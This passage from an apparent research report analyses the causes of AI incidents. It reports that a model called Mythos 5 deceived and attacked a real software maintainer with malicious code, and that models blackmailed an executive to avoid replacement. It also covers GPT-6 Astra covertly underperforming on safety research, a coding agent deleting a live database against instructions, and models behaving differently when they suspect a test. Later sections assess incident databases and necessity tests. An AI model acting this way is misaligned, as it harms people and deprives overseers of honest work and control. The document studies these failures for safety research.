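- open internet access, with no monitoring designed to watch the test live
- the lack of any instruction against using the internet this way or deceiving people

The original runs already show that the unsanctioned behaviour did not require an apparently impossible task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs when it received the faulty instructions. But UK AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. An apparently impossible task may still have encouraged the behaviour, as it seems to have done in the Hugging Face intrusion.

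### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack is that it mistook them for simulations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October alongside a separate study by Anthropic, presents an attempt to test this explanation.

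Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, a model's history grows too long for it to read at once, so the software periodically replaces that history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator wrote the responses to its commands, so its actions had no effect outside the experiment.

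The edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every run the researchers observed. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. Once about four edits were in place, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when they let it proceed with the task.

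The researchers then added a section to the summary with the words DO NOT ATTACK. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, but it is clearly far below the rate without the section. So the lack of a prohibition made the attack much more likely at this point in the task, but wasn't necessary for it. The test may understate the effect of a prohibition, because this one was in a summary that contained contradictory statements. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a limit on scope would normally come in the user's or operator's instructions.

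### Before and after the attack begins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes re-runs of the same incident, with more hopeful results for early warnings. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack began, adding a warning that its actions could harm real people. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 went on to attack fell from 83% to 13%. Evidence that the people were real had little effect once an attack was under way.

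| Source | Stage | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae, on Anthropic's re-runs | Before the attack | None | Attack began in 83% of runs |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's re-runs | Before the attack | Warning about harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | About to submit the code | 16 edits about the target and setting | Attack went ahead in every observed run |
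| Järviniemi and colleagues | About to submit the code | The same edits and "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attack went ahead in 12% |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's re-runs | Attack under way | None | Model stopped by itself in 2% |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's re-runs | Attack under way | Evidence that the people were real | Model stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes described the plan as already checked, and later warnings had little effect. This would explain why the two organisations got such different results from similar information, since Järviniemi and colleagues added theirs after Mythos 5 had chosen a target and prepared the code. But the wording of the edits also differed, so a cleaner test would put the same sentence at several points in one transcript.

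The early warning gives an unusually direct estimate of the probability of necessity. Among runs in which the attack began without a warning, the missing warning was a but-for cause in at least

$$1 - \frac{0.13}{0.83} = 0.84$$

or 84% of them. It was still not a necessary condition, since the attack began in 13% of runs that had the warning. An engineer should certainly add the warning, and should not rely on it to prevent something catastrophic.

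### How much depends on the starting point

The choice of starting point also changes which models look dangerous. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays and three other models did so in 0–13%, which suggests something particular to Mythos 5. But when Järviniemi and colleagues started other models from the later point and gave them a summary of Mythos 5's work, all of the seven models in that comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 attacked.

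The same researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
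| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

GPT-5.5 never attacked in the new scenarios, though it often did in the re-runs of the July incident. Its reasoning helps explain the difference. When it held back in the new scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope. A model that holds back because of obstacles may attack once it is more capable or the target is easier. If a failure never happens without $X$ in a set of re-runs, something other than the absence of $X$ may have prevented it.

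UK AISI also distinguished starting sabotage from continuing it when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, never began sabotage unprompted, but it continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Threats of replacement and conflicts of goals

Researchers can also invent the whole situation, which gives them more control than a record of a real incident does. In the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models free access to a fictional company's email. They wrote the scenarios to leave the model few good options, and nobody was at risk.

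In the main scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. This version combined two possible motives, a threat to the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's, which the researchers then separated.

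| | Threat of replacement | No threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of goals | Blackmail was common | Many models still leaked secret designs to a rival company |
| No conflict of goals | Many models still used blackmail, usually less often | No model used blackmail |

Neither motive is necessary for harmful behaviour in these scenarios, because each had an effect without the other. A model may still need at least one of them, which would fit the result in the bottom right cell. But the evidence for this is less complete than it looks in the table, because the researchers tested the conflict alone with a different harmful act, leaking secrets instead of blackmail.

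The July attack also counts against the broader claim. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had threatened to replace Mythos 5, and Infobae reports that Anthropic found the model stayed focused on its assigned task throughout. It deceived a real person because deception looked like a way to finish the exercise. A condition that covers both cases would have to be something like "a strong reason to act", which would rule out very little.

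Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also varied the threat of replacement, along with other features of simulated work inside an AI company. Varying several features at once can reveal effects that occur only when features are combined, which removing one factor at a time would miss.

### Matched tasks

OpenAI made a similar comparison after its staff noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on some safety research without admitting it, for instance by dropping solutions that worked and making up obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compares the model's results on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI reported no injury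 or damage from these tests.

The gap is large relative to what the model could do, since under the safety framing it lost at least 6 of every 16 items that it would have completed under the capabilities framing. But the safety framing was probably not the cause of any given failure, because the model also failed 84% of items under the capabilities framing. If the tasks were otherwise alike, Tian and Pearl's limits put the probability that the safety framing was necessary for a given failure between 7% and 18%. An investigator therefore could not tell from one poor piece of safety work whether the model had held back, but a comparison of many tasks shows that it sometimes did.

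A gap of this size also takes far more data to detect than the one in the Mythos 5 replays. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 16% rate, researchers need roughly 490 items under each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The experiment identified a condition that changes the behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. To find the cause, the company might have to repeat parts of the training with one component removed, which costs much more than repeating a task.

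### Removing lines from Grok's instructions

Companies can run the same kind of test soon after a failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The posts harmed people through abuse, which is far less severe than mass death. xAI later said it had removed and varied parts of Grok's standing instructions to find which ones produced the posts.

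xAI blamed three instructions given to Grok: to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its other values, including when the user's post was extremist. The company removed them and attributed the problem to an update to the surrounding software, which had been live for 16 hours, and not to the underlying model.

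xAI had everything a re-run needs: the model, the old instructions and the posts that Grok had been answering. But its account gave no rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether each passage was enough alone or whether the offensive posts needed all three. Nor does removing the lines clear the model of blame. Another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler, in which case both the instructions and the model's training were but-for causes. Running the old instructions on several models would test that.

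### Intended or confused

The rate at which a model attacks does not show why it attacks. Some researchers use the term "model forensics" for finding out whether a harmful act was intended or came from confusion. Anthropic argues that this matters in practice because a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. Clearer information could help a model that misses the harm, while one that goes ahead knowingly might need different training or tighter limits on what it can do.

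The distinction can be hard to draw, as in the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, which sounds like confusion, so Järviniemi and colleagues examined its reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

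All of these errors supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should sometimes also produce bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found none. They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever conclusion let it continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The behaviour therefore falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a deliberate attack on a person the model knew was real.

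The finding also limits what the re-runs can show. The researchers could change what Mythos 5 read, but they could not directly set what it believed. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognise the maintainer as real, but it may have concluded otherwise while working on the task. The edits therefore show that a lack of information about the target was not necessary for the attack, but they do not quite rule out that a false belief about the target was.

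Most of the evidence about intention comes from the model's own words, which are not fully reliable. Depending on the model, 43–89% of the runs with an attack contained no written reasoning about real-world harm. In those runs, the model may have failed to notice the danger, or noticed it without writing that down. OpenAI's matched tasks partly avoid this problem, because comparing them would reveal a gap even if the model's reasoning were missing or false.

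### Conditions that a re-run cannot restore

Repeating an incident requires access to the model involved, but companies retire old models and withhold dangerous ones. OpenAI withheld the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, so outside investigators could not query it. A similar model may be a poor substitute, because rates of the same behavior differ widely even between versions from the same company.

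Models may also notice that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model's own statements determined the groups, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but the gap is too wide to ignore. Noticing a simulation can also raise the rate, because a model may attack more freely when it thinks nobody will be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their re-runs for this reason. In 89% of its runs in their new scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

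XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the fall in attacks among newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that these models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. To separate these explanations and establish whether newer models are safer, researchers would need scenarios realistic enough that both old and new models rarely suspect a test.

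The setting also includes other people. During the original attack, an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" while trying to put the code back. In a re-run, a simulator has to predict how the maintainer and other developers would react. If the model's persistence depends on those reactions, the measured rate depends partly on the simulator's predictions.

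Decisions made inside an organisation are the hardest conditions to vary. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A re-run without internet access would protect the maintainer, but it could not show whether a regular review would have led staff to cut the connection in time. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which its models reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic says that one outside partner built all four tests, and that a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without it. Researchers can correct the configuration and run the model again, but they cannot re-run the partner's checks with different staff or a later deadline. Evidence on those conditions has to come from comparing organisations.

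## Causes recorded in AI incident databases

Researchers can use AI incident databases, which hold hundreds or thousands of real incidents, to test the conditions that re-runs cannot vary. Some entries involve deaths, but most involve lesser harm, such as a wrongful arrest or a deleted database. No study based on these databases has found a factor that was present in every serious case. Most could not have found one, because press reports seldom establish why a system failed, and coders record the causes they suspect but not which causes were absent. The databases have been more useful for finding counterexamples.

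### What the collections hold

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes how the AI Incident Database was modelled on two older systems. The US aviation accident database adds the findings of an expert investigation to each case. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each software security flaw a number and leaves the analysis to others. McGregor mostly followed the second model because the organisation behind the project included technology companies and civil society groups that often disagreed. The database therefore gave no official analysis and let outside groups add their own classifications.

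Each incident has a number that links all the reports about it. Incident 3, for example, had 18 reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software in those aircraft probably does not count as AI, so anyone looking for what the deadliest entries have in common must first decide whether to keep this one.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what editors now write for each incident: a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer, the people or interests harmed, and the systems involved. The list has no field for the cause. The other main collections vary in how much they add to these fields. Their January 2024 sizes, given below, come from *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich), a survey of safety and security incidents.

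| Collection | What one record covers | Size | What it records about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One event, with the reports about it | 632 incidents in January 2024 | Causes appear only in optional classifications |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard, built from groups of news stories | At least 1,143 child-related incidents by 2026 | The main labels cover harm, severity, people affected and place |
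| AIAAIC, a repository run by volunteers and journalists | An incident or controversy | 1,294 entries in January 2024 | The main labels cover risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database, with new labels | Depends on the AI Incident Database | A general classification of causes |
| Agent Incident Registry | One event, campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | 487 records in September 2026 | How the failure began, who acted and what safeguards existed, if a source gives this |

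*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) goes into the most detail about how failures happen. Its 487 records come from a search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, which found 602 candidates before duplicates were merged. Each record has a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 describe harm to a real person or organisation. Most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated before anyone came to harm.

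### How entry rules create patterns

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude an event from the database if the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. This is a but-for test, so the AI system will appear to be a but-for cause of every incident in the database because of how editors selected them.

The databases' rule on near misses usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. As a result, built-in safeguards were missing or did not work in nearly every event that qualifies. An analyst could mistake this effect of the rule for evidence about what failures require. To learn how much such safeguards matter, the analyst would need the excluded events.

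How editors count events also affects how common a cause looks. When an event involves the same system as an earlier incident, with similar causes and harm, editors can file it as a "variant" of that incident instead of as a new one. A fault that recurs in one product may therefore look rarer than it is.

### How a cause gets into a record

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, distinguish an incident's observable characteristics from its underlying factors. At the waterworks, the excess chlorine and the forty people in hospital were observable, but finding the fouled sensor and the missing check would require access to the equipment and the software. Turri and Dzombak compared three AI incident databases and found that they described an incident's location or industry but not its causes. They recommend recording observable details much more fully, including changes to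 a system's data and any retraining, so that researchers can work out the underlying factors later.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy tries to fill this gap for the AI Incident Database. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it to record what a system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical faults led to the harm. They illustrate it with incident 72, in which a social network's automatic translation turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. The annotators work in steps:

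1. They label the system's goal as "Translation", which is clear from the news reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods the database lists for them.
3. They combine this with expert knowledge of how translation systems work, and choose the methods this system probably used.
4. They look up earlier incidents that involved those methods and see which failure causes the database lists.
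5. They choose the likely failure causes for the new incident.

Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure but still fairly confident. They also link each label to the passages that support it. None of these steps involves examining the translation system. An expert might suspect that the system was trained on too few examples of the user's language, but only someone with access to the system could check.

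Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents when they published. About 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". The average incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Goals are nearly always known, so most of the "potential" labels must be for methods and causes. If the percentages cover all three kinds of label and every goal was known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were "known". Pittaras and McGregor say that outsiders can often find out a system's methods but seldom the exact causes of its failure, so the figure for causes alone is probably lower.

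The fourth step also allows one guess to influence the next. Suppose experts guess that poor training data caused the first three translation incidents. The annotators of the fourth will see that label three times before they choose their own. Eventually every translation incident could have the label, giving it a perfect consistency of 1, even though annotators had only followed one another and nobody had confirmed the cause.

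A missing label is also hard to interpret. Annotators label a cause when they think it is likely, but they have no label for a cause that somebody investigated and ruled out. A missing label may therefore mean only that the journalist did not mention the cause, so it is not enough for a counterexample. Kumar and colleagues avoid this confusion by writing "unknown" when the sources lack the information, which also shows how much is missing. The sources do not establish whether a safeguard held or failed in 390 of their 487 records. The level of access that the agent's tools had is unknown in all 487.

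### Agreement between coders

If two people read the same report and name different causes, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, or the categories are unclear. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, measured how often this happens. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children and calculated agreement between two coders on a random sample of 150, using Krippendorff's alpha:

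$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm but 0.67 for the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones down to 0.67. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

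An alpha of 0.67 means that the coders chose different failure modes for roughly 27% of the incidents, as estimated from how often each mode appears in the full set. One of the hardest distinctions was between violating the norms of a setting and breaking formal rules. Together these two failure modes account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so the confusion affects some of the study's largest categories. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but the labels they agreed on may still be wrong.

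Other collections provide less evidence of how reliable their labels are. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record, but they report no agreement figure because that person could see the original labels. In the study by May and colleagues, one author did all the coding.

Language models could classify far more incidents than people can, but they may be too quick to blame someone. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, asked a model to judge simulated robot accidents that none of the participants had caused. The model blamed someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. They also gave it 184 logs of tasks that groups of AI agents had failed. With the best prompts, it identified the agent responsible in 51% of cases and the decisive step in 34%. The model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

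### Searching for a shared cause

In an early study, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) set out to show that many AI products do not work. They began with more than 800 AIAAIC entries and kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused the harm. This focus made the study unlikely to find organisational causes. Through repeated rounds of tagging, they identified ten kinds of failure. Some systems were given an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a person's face, while others lacked safety features or could not do what their sellers claimed.

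No single kind of failure covers all 283 cases, and the taxonomy lists its categories without counts. The categories describe the failure that stood out, so a case filed under "overstated capabilities" does not disprove the claim that harm requires a missing safety feature, because the system may have lacked one too. Raji and colleagues also excluded failures in the surroundings that caused harm through the technology, so their categories cannot be used to test theories about ignored warnings or relaxed safety norms.

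May and colleagues looked at more severe harm but used much broader categories. They began with about 2,400 entries from four databases and kept 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023 that threatened safety, security or both. They coded the origin of each as either misbehaviour by the AI system or misuse by a person. Of the 132 incidents that threatened only safety, 123 involved misbehaviour and nine involved misuse. Thirty of the 132 involved deaths and 26 involved injuries.

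Neither misuse nor misbehaviour was present in every serious case. The published percentages imply that two or three of the misuse incidents had serious consequences for safety, which would refute the claim that serious harm requires an AI system to misbehave. But the line between the categories is unclear. For example, May and colleagues coded a case as misuse in which delivery drivers had to take unsafe routes because of an AI navigation system, though another coder could reasonably have called it misbehaviour. If the two or three serious cases were similar, they could also be recoded as misbehaviour and would no longer be counterexamples.

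The incidents are also less varied than Dion would recommend. Tesla's driver assistance systems account for 50 of the 132 safety incidents, and features shared by those 50 may reflect one company's cars more than AI failures in general.

Jiao and colleagues used finer categories but recorded only the most direct failure mode in each incident. The most common, violating the norms of a setting, was recorded in 398 of the 1,331 incidents, or 30%. The other 933 may also have involved norm violations that were not counted because another failure was more direct. Under this rule, a condition could be present in every incident and still have a low count.

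In two of their cases, the rule leaves out a missing safeguard. In the first, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They also mention that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, but they do not count this. In the second, a 14-year-old died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot for months. They coded this as a design that encourages excessive reliance, and mention the lack of any response to signs of self-harm only in a note. It might be worth checking all 1,331 incidents for missing safeguards, but the dataset does not allow it.

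Jiao and colleagues say that their pairings of harms with failures show only that the two appeared together, not that the failures caused the harms. They also report that the most severe kinds of harm are spread across many failure modes. This makes it unlikely that one direct failure caused all of them, though an earlier shared condition is still possible. The study included an incident only if the report had enough detail to code a failure mode, so harm from a system that seemed to have no fault would be hard to include.

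### Accidents that needed several failures

Robot accidents provide evidence about how failures combine. Du and Chen compiled 42 public records, mainly from US workplace safety agencies, and grouped them by causal pattern to make their simulated accidents realistic. Many of the records describe deaths or injuries, but they go back to 1984, and many of the robots probably would not count as AI.

| Causal pattern | Records |
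|---|---|
| A single wrong command | 11 |
| A required safeguard that nobody applied, such as a lockout or a supervisor | 11 |
| An unexpected start during maintenance | 7 |
| A defeated protection, or one event that forestalled another | 6 |
| A mixture of failures that together caused the accident | 6 |
| An error passed along a chain of commands | 1 |

In every accident with several failures, all the failures were necessary, so each was a but-for cause. None of these accidents resembled the waterworks case, in which two AI systems each sent an order that was enough by itself to cause the harm. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, testing one factor at a time will miss fewer causes than it would if cases like the waterworks were common.

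The pattern could also come from how people write accident reports. Once an inspector has found enough failures to explain an injury, they have little reason to look for a second set that would also have been enough. Although each failure was necessary to its own accident, no pattern covers more than 11 of the 42 records.

The 11 records of a single wrong command are weak counterexamples to the idea that serious accidents require two or more interacting faults, because a short inspection report may omit the second fault. The 42 entries also should not be read as 42 accidents, since one is a published analysis of 41 deaths and others are lists of common accident patterns. Du and Chen collected the records to design a test for software that assigns responsibility, and rough groupings are enough for that purpose.

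### Counterexamples among AI agents

The Agent Incident Registry can refute some claims because its coders record several features of each event separately. One is that AI agents cause harm only when somebody attacks or tricks them. In 124 of the records, an agent acted and a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. There was no attacker in 77 of those, so an attacker was involved in at most 47. The condition's consistency is therefore at most 47/124, or 0.38, which is far too low for a necessary condition.

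In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Safety tests that always include an attacker cannot reproduce failures like this, which involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined one such test, InjecAgent, and found an attacker in all 1,054 of its cases.

The registry is also relevant to the claim that harm requires an AI system that can act without a person's approval. In 31 records, somebody was harmed after a person acted on an AI system's output. These are good candidates for counterexamples, at least for ordinary incidents. But we can't confirm from the records that the system was unable to act alone, because none of them includes information about tool access.

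More direct evidence comes from agents that had to ask for confirmation before an important step. Two of the 81 records in which a generative AI system acted and caused harm involved such an agent. That is too few to refute the claim without a closer look. If coders wrongly marked 5% of agents as needing confirmation, the 81 records would have a 92% chance of containing at least two such errors. The two agents might also have needed confirmation only to connect to a tool, not to take the harmful action. Rereading the two records would settle whether either explanation is correct.

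The share of records that involve harm is a poor basis for judging autonomy. Among records of generative systems that acted, 8% of those for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents involve real harm. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which almost never harm anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how each event came to light, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

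Other sets of agent incidents are much smaller. Even if all 44 of METR's agent incidents from May 2026 shared a factor, up to 6.6% of similar incidents could still lack it (95% upper bound). For OpenAI's 19 published cases, the bound would be 15%. Both bounds assume a random sample, but OpenAI chose which of its cases to publish.

Coders cannot yet check most of the conditions that accident theory suggests. They would need to know about earlier written warnings, past breaches of safety limits and the specification of each safeguard, and none of the five collections has a main field for any of these. Court filings and official investigations sometimes contain this information, and Atherton and McGregor already ask editors to prefer such documents when available. A researcher could start with the incidents that these documents cover and mark each condition as present, absent or unknown.

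## Tests of necessity across cases

Researchers in other industries have coded accidents in this way and tested the results with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) and necessary condition analysis (NCA). Their studies cover events from near misses in a hospital to explosions that killed dozens of people. None of the AI incident studies described so far used QCA or NCA.

### Industrial and hospital accidents

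*Generation paths of major production safety accidents* (Zhou, Zhang and Fu, 2023) compared 18 major industrial accidents in China with 19 lesser ones. China classes an accident as major if it kills at least ten people or does comparable damage. *A systemic approach to accident prevention* (Liu, Zhang and Feng, 2025) coded 80 Chinese accident reports using Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control. In Finland, *Laadullinen vertaileva analyysi terveydenhuollon vaaratapahtumiin myötävaikuttavista tekijöistä* (Lehesvuo and Nordin, 2026) compared 11 incidents that harmed hospital patients with nine near misses. Researchers have also applied both methods to 45 incidents in China's electric power industry.

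| Study | Cases | Conditions tested | Strongest result | Treated as necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 major accidents, 19 lesser ones | 5 | Weak outside supervision: consistency 0.905 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 accidents, 16 from each of five industries | 4 | Feedback errors and failures within organisations: NCA effect sizes above 0.1 | Yes |
| Lehesvuo and Nordin | 11 harmful incidents, 9 near misses | 5 | Staff error: consistency 1 | Yes, in effect |
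| Power industry | 45 incidents | 6 | Unsafe behaviour: consistency 0.875 | No |

None of these studies included days on which nothing went wrong, so they can help explain why some accidents are worse than others but not why accidents happen.

"Necessary" also has a looser meaning here than in the strict definition. Zhou and colleagues called weak supervision necessary because its consistency was 0.905, and QCA researchers conventionally accept anything above 0.9. They scored weak supervision from 0 to 1 based on how many safety policies the provincial government had issued in the previous three years. Every major accident has an outcome score of 1, so a consistency of 0.905 means that the 18 scores for weak supervision add up to about 16.3. As many as three of the 18 could be below 0.5, which would put those accidents in provinces with fairly strong supervision.

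The paper also contradicts itself on this point. It describes five combinations of conditions that lead to a major accident. One passage lists weak supervision as a core condition of the fourth and fifth combinations, and another cites the same two as proof that major accidents can happen under supervision. If the second passage is right, weak supervision is not necessary for a major accident.

The lesser accidents are useful for checking the other scores. Abnormal behaviour by workers, such as breaking a rule or making an operating error, had a consistency of 0.877 for major accidents and 0.921 for lesser ones. Such behaviour may well contribute to both, but it doesn't help explain why some accidents killed more people.

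The power industry study's conclusion depended on its statistical cut-off. Poor safety management by the company had a large NCA effect size, 0.53, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4.9% of the time. The researchers required less than 1%, so they concluded that nothing was necessary. Poor management would have passed the statistical test used by Liu and colleagues, who required less than 5%.

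### A minimum is not a trigger

Liu and colleagues counted four kinds of error in each accident report: faulty instructions or checks from the organisations in charge, faulty feedback to those organisations, failures within an organisation, and errors in the work under their control. They concluded that feedback errors and failures within organisations were necessary for severe accidents.

Their own QCA results suggest exceptions. In coal mining and in transport, one route to a high death toll involved few feedback errors. In the chemical industry, one route involved few failures within organisations. So neither condition was necessary in all five industries, although feedback errors appeared in every route to a severe chemical accident.

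An NCA threshold is the minimum level of a condition needed for an outcome, and meeting it may not be enough to produce that outcome. For chemical accidents, reaching the 40% level on the scale of deaths required feedback errors at only the 0.6% level on their own scale, which is almost no requirement. Liu and colleagues misread this result when they write that such a small increase may trigger that many deaths. They make the same mistake with coal mining, where they say that control errors at the 5.3% level can lead to the maximum financial loss.

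Part of the pattern probably also comes from using reports to count errors. An explosion that kills a hundred people gets a bigger investigation than one that kills three, and a bigger investigation looks at more organisations and finds more mistakes. Severe accidents would then have high error counts even if the errors had no effect on how many people died.

### Errors in a Finnish hospital

Lehesvuo and Nordin report the clearest result. Staff had made an error in all 11 incidents that harmed a patient, but in only five of the nine near misses. If errors were unrelated to harm, a split this uneven would occur about 2.6% of the time.

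However, the researchers had better records of the harmful incidents. Each had an investigation report, while eight of the nine near misses had only the original notification, so an error in a near miss was easier to overlook. The definition of staff error was also broad. It included late diagnoses, inadequate monitoring and mistakes with medicines, so it resembles an "or" statement with many alternatives. Even if we accept all the codes, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful incidents without a staff error is 24%, because there were only 11 cases.

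The five conditions don't fully separate harmful incidents from near misses either, because three of the harmful incidents have the same codes as three of the near misses. Something the researchers did not code, possibly luck, determined whether those patients were harmed.

### Conditions that rule a failure out

Another approach starts from the safe cases. Schoon, Melamed and colleagues (2019), in *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence*, looked for conditions under which a rare event never happens. This is a search for necessary conditions in reverse. If a failure $O$ never happens when $A$ is present, then the absence of $A$ is necessary for the failure:

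$$(A \Rightarrow \neg O) \Leftrightarrow (O \Rightarrow \neg A)$$

One study applied the method to political violence, using data on 5,155 country-years (one country in one year). Violent infighting between groups that shared power began in 14 of them. All 14 were in countries that had no more than 27 million people and had at some point been under imperial rule, so both conditions look necessary for infighting in these data.

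With so few events, chance could easily explain this. The larger countries made up about 17% of the data. If size made no difference and the 14 events were independent, the probability that all of them would fall in smaller countries is $0.83^{14}$, or about 7%. For countries with no imperial past, which made up about 10% of the data, the probability is 23%. A combination of three conditions covered 37% of the safe cases, which is much harder to explain by chance (the probability is about 0.2%). But seven yes-or-no conditions can form 2,186 different combinations, and a search through that many will find some striking results by chance.

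Schoon and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, in which 19 of the 20 conditions were random noise and two observations were enough to establish a pattern. The method still ruled out between 17% and 79% of the observations, and more when the event was rarer. This is a concern for applying it to catastrophes, because a rarer event has fewer chances to produce a counterexample. If no AI catastrophe has ever happened, every feature that AI systems have had so far would appear to rule one out.

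The method is safer for its intended purpose of narrowing a large dataset before further analysis. Schoon and colleagues also let analysts require more than two observations. They resampled the data to check their result, but resampling only reuses existing cases, so it can't produce a counterexample that nobody has recorded.

### An illustration with eight AI cases

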